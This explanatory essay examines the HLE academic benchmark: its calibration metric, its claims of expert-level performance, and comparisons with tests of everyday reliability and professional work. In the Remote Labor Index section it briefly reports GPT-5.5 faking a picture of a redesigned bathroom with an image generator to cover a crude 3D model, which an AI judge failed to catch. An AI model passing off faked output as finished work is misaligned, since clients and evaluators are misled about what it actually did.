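The organizers use the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. To calculate it, a tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group:

calibration error = √( Σ (nᵢ / N) × (confidenceᵢ − accuracyᵢ)² )

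Here nᵢ is the number of answers in group i and N is the total. If a model's confidence is always 90% and its accuracy is 10%, all its answers fall in one group and the error is 80 points. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight. If half of a model's answers have a gap of 40 points and the other half have none, the error is about 28 points, while the simple average is 20.

The first models tested had calibration errors ranging from 73 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 89 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered fewer than 3% of the questions correctly, so its stated confidence must typically have been above 90%. Part of the error may come from the marking, because the judge records 100% confidence when a model doesn't state any.

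The top model on Scale AI's leaderboard of November 2026 has a calibration error of 39 points, much lower than that of earlier models. But the error falls as accuracy rises, even if a model's stated confidence stays the same. A model that gave 94% confidence for every answer would have an error of 86 points if it were right 8% of the time, and 39 points if it were right 55% of the time. The top model may therefore be little better than its predecessors at recognizing its mistakes.

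Two models just below it have almost the same accuracy but very different calibration errors. One scores 46.5% with an error of 20, and the other scores 46.4% with an error of 51. The second is nearly certain of almost everything, including the roughly half it gets wrong. The first expresses much more doubt, which gives users some warning of when to check its answers.

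## What a high score shows about expert-level AI

A model with a high HLE score can answer short academic questions in more subjects than any one person could master. Much expert work is different. In mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 answered 59% of HLE correctly without tools but completed only about 16% of a set of freelance projects well enough for a client to accept. On the other hand, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, when the best published HLE score was only 74%.

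### What the organizers claimed

Phan and colleagues wrote in their 2025 preprint that high accuracy on HLE would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions and knowledge of cutting-edge science. They added that high accuracy alone would not suggest that a model could do research autonomously or was an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. They did not specify what score would count as high.

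*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, has the same claim and the same caveat, but the organizers toned down other parts. They removed the preprint's description of HLE as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind" and its suggestion that HLE might be the last academic exam models would need. They also took "Humanity's Last Exam" out of the title and used the abbreviation almost throughout. They now hoped that HLE would "hasten the transition" to more open-ended benchmarks. The journal may have suggested the changes, but they were sensible because the organizers had already started HLE-Rolling, which made it hard to call the original exam final.

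The name had encouraged people to expect more. The Star's headline was "When AI passes this test, look out", and the contact address on the preprint began with "agibenchmark". Some developers also link the test to general AI. In *ReThinker*, a paper from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) call scientific reasoning a key indicator of progress toward general-purpose AI and use HLE as their main example of an expert-level test.

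### The missing human score

It is hard to call a score expert-level without knowing how experts would do. Neither version of the HLE paper reports a measured human score, and no one seems to have published one since. Some papers repeat a figure of about 90% for human experts, but its origin is unclear. It may have been confused with the estimated expert score on MMLU, which was 89.8%. It is also suspiciously high, since errors in the answer key mean that a person who answered every HLE question correctly would score only about 85%.

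Measuring a human score on HLE would be difficult. The exam covers more than a hundred subjects, and a mathematician working alone would probably fail nearly everything outside mathematics. The testers would have to find a specialist for each question, allow perhaps several hours for it, and decide whether the specialist could use a library. The result would be the score of a large university faculty rather than of one expert. A model that matched it would have broader knowledge than any person, but it could still be worse than the specialists in some fields.

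The overall score does not show which fields those are. Because mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, a model could reach 74% by scoring 90% in mathematics and 63% in everything else. Scores for each subject, compared with those of specialists in that subject, would be much better evidence of expertise.

The organizers' claim is easier to defend if "expert-level" describes the questions, since specialists wrote them and most require graduate training to answer. But calling the questions expert-level is a weaker claim than saying a model is as good as an expert.

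### Obscure facts and practice for the exam

Some questions may not require much expertise either. The organizers allowed questions on "highly specific topics" and gave trivia and local customs as examples. Someone who grew up with a local custom could know it without any training. The difficulty filter made such questions attractive, since an obscure fact is usually easier to find than a deep problem.

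Obscure facts have some value in a test. Specialists are useful partly because they know details that are not in the textbooks, and a model that knows many such details has probably learned a lot else. The objection also applies less to mathematics, where a contributor can't rely as easily on an unpublished fact. No one has measured how much of HLE is deep rather than merely obscure. Asking specialists to attempt the questions and rate their importance would help measure this.

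Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, object more broadly that exam scores mean less for models than for people. Someone who passes the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, because the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. A model might answer the same questions correctly and still be unable to counsel a nervous client. They also think developers are training models to climb the leaderboard, so rising scores show only that models have become better at this type of question.

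Tang and colleagues' work resembles cramming in some ways, because their software generates expert-level questions with answers and they train a model on the solutions that turn out to be correct. But their system also did better than its rivals on GAIA and XBench, two tests that involve searching the web, so the gains were not confined to HLE. These results don't show whether the gains extend to professional work, but researchers can test that directly.

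Riemer and Peter advise people who use AI at work to build tests from their own tasks. This is good advice for a company choosing a model, but it is less useful to a government that wants to compare this year's models with last year's, because private tests all measure different things. The organizers' best argument for HLE is that it gives scientists and policymakers a common reference point. Anyone can run the same 2,500 questions, and a judge model can mark the answers cheaply.

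### Hard theorems and easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a proof. The original hypothesis, from 1859, is about a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, and the generalized version covers a family of such functions.

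HLE could not have tested whether a model can prove an open conjecture, because its contributors had to know the answers to their questions. It also asks for a final answer, which a model can sometimes guess, while Lean accepts only a complete proof. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher whom Riemer and Peter quote, considers the ability to tackle "previously unimaginable questions" more essential to humanity than anything a static test can capture. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would only partly show this ability, since a person thought of the question, but it is much closer to research than answering anything in HLE.

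This doesn't mean that a model with a similar HLE score could do research reliably. Researchers need only one correct proof, so they can run a model many times and use Lean to reject the failed attempts, whereas every wrong answer lowers an HLE score.

Humanity's First Exam, by Kelly and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, tests how consistently models succeed at things almost anyone can do. It has 544 prompts in groups of four closely related ones. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four prompts in a group correctly on every try, the average success rate fell to 85.8%.

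If a model gets four tries at each prompt, it needs 16 correct answers to pass a group. A model that made errors at random 3% of the time would pass only 61% of the groups (0.97¹⁶). The actual pass rate is much higher, which suggests that the errors are concentrated in certain groups. 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception tasks, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

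HLE is poorly suited to finding such weaknesses, because testers usually run each question once and only 14% of the questions include images. However, Humanity's First Exam also selects for difficulty. Each group started from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, and reviewers kept only prompts on which a failure would look absurd. Its scores therefore probably understate how reliable models are on everyday questions.

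### Tests of professional work

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) object in *Agents' Last Exam* that HLE tests what a model knows, not what it can do. Their team, led by the University of California, Berkeley, built a benchmark of 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of computer-based work. Specialists contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The AI gets a computer with professional software and up to five hours to produce a finished file, such as a financial workbook, a 3D model or the instructions for a cutting machine. A script typically checks for disqualifying faults, such as a cutting tool that would hit something, before measuring quality.

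OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best on the 152 public tasks, completing 24% in the company's Codex software. Claude Fable 5 completed 22%. No system completed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks.

Sun and colleagues also found that about three quarters of the failures of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. They concluded that the main bottleneck was knowledge of the field. This complicates their distinction between knowing and doing, because much of the knowledge the agent lacked was practical, such as when to use a specialist program instead of writing a quick script. HLE does little to measure that kind of knowledge.

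Hendrycks had turned to professional work the previous autumn as a senior author of *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), again with a team from CAIS and Scale AI. The team wrote that it was unclear how progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning translated into economic value. They collected completed projects, mostly by buying them from freelancers, and kept 240, in areas such as architecture, product design and video animation. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

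Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent automated 2.5% of projects, and by mid-2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The first published figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model before the testers could finish, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

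Better conditions probably account for some of the rise. In the 2026 tests, a second agent criticized each model's work and sent it back for revision, and each project could take up to 24 hours. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount, because it costs more to run.

The table compares HLE scores without tools and automation rates for five models:

| Model | HLE | Remote Labor Index |
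|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 24.5%† | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33%* | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39%* | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40%* | 1.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59% | 15.8% |

*Text-only questions, from Alibaba's tests. †From the leaderboard scores that Riemer and Peter quote.

Fable 5 is well ahead on both, which is some evidence that models with higher exam scores also do more useful work. The other four models don't follow this pattern. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest HLE score of the four but completed only three projects, while Opus 4.6 completed ten and Grok 4, which has the lowest score, completed five. These numbers are small and the models ran in different agent software, so the mismatch could be partly chance. The two tests of professional work also rank Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 differently. Fable 5 completed more than twice as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5, but slightly fewer of the tasks in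 Agents' Last Exam.

The Remote Labor Index is also much harder to mark than HLE. CAIS built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models matched that of the human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. Catching this requires opening the 3D file to inspect it, and AI judges are still bad at using 3D software. The judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so it may be good enough for comparing them.

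Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could replace a freelancer. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but point out that its tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with people, and finding out what a client wants is often a large part of the job.

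### Hendrycks's definition of AGI

Also in October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined AGI as AI that can match or exceed the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, and made each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The paper's website still showed these two scores in August 2026.

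GPT-5 got 9 points for general knowledge and 10 for mathematics, but none for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Its score of only 25% on HLE is consistent with these results, because the definition of AGI requires the mathematics of a well-educated adult, while HLE tests that of a specialist. A model could do very well on HLE and still be far from AGI by this definition, because full marks for knowledge, mathematics and reasoning would add up to only 30%.

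Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers this approach a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects to its equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still earns nine points for its speed, although it is doubtful whether a system that cannot retain anything new is generally intelligent. HLE's weights are at least as arbitrary, since mathematics counts ten times as much as engineering.

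The two projects suggest that Hendrycks regards an exam like HLE as a measure of a few abilities in which models are already strong. He may have held this view earlier, since the HLE preprint had the same caveat about AGI for which the *Nature* version cites *A Definition of AGI*. He has not given up on exams, as CAIS and Scale AI released HLE-Diamond eleven months after the two papers.
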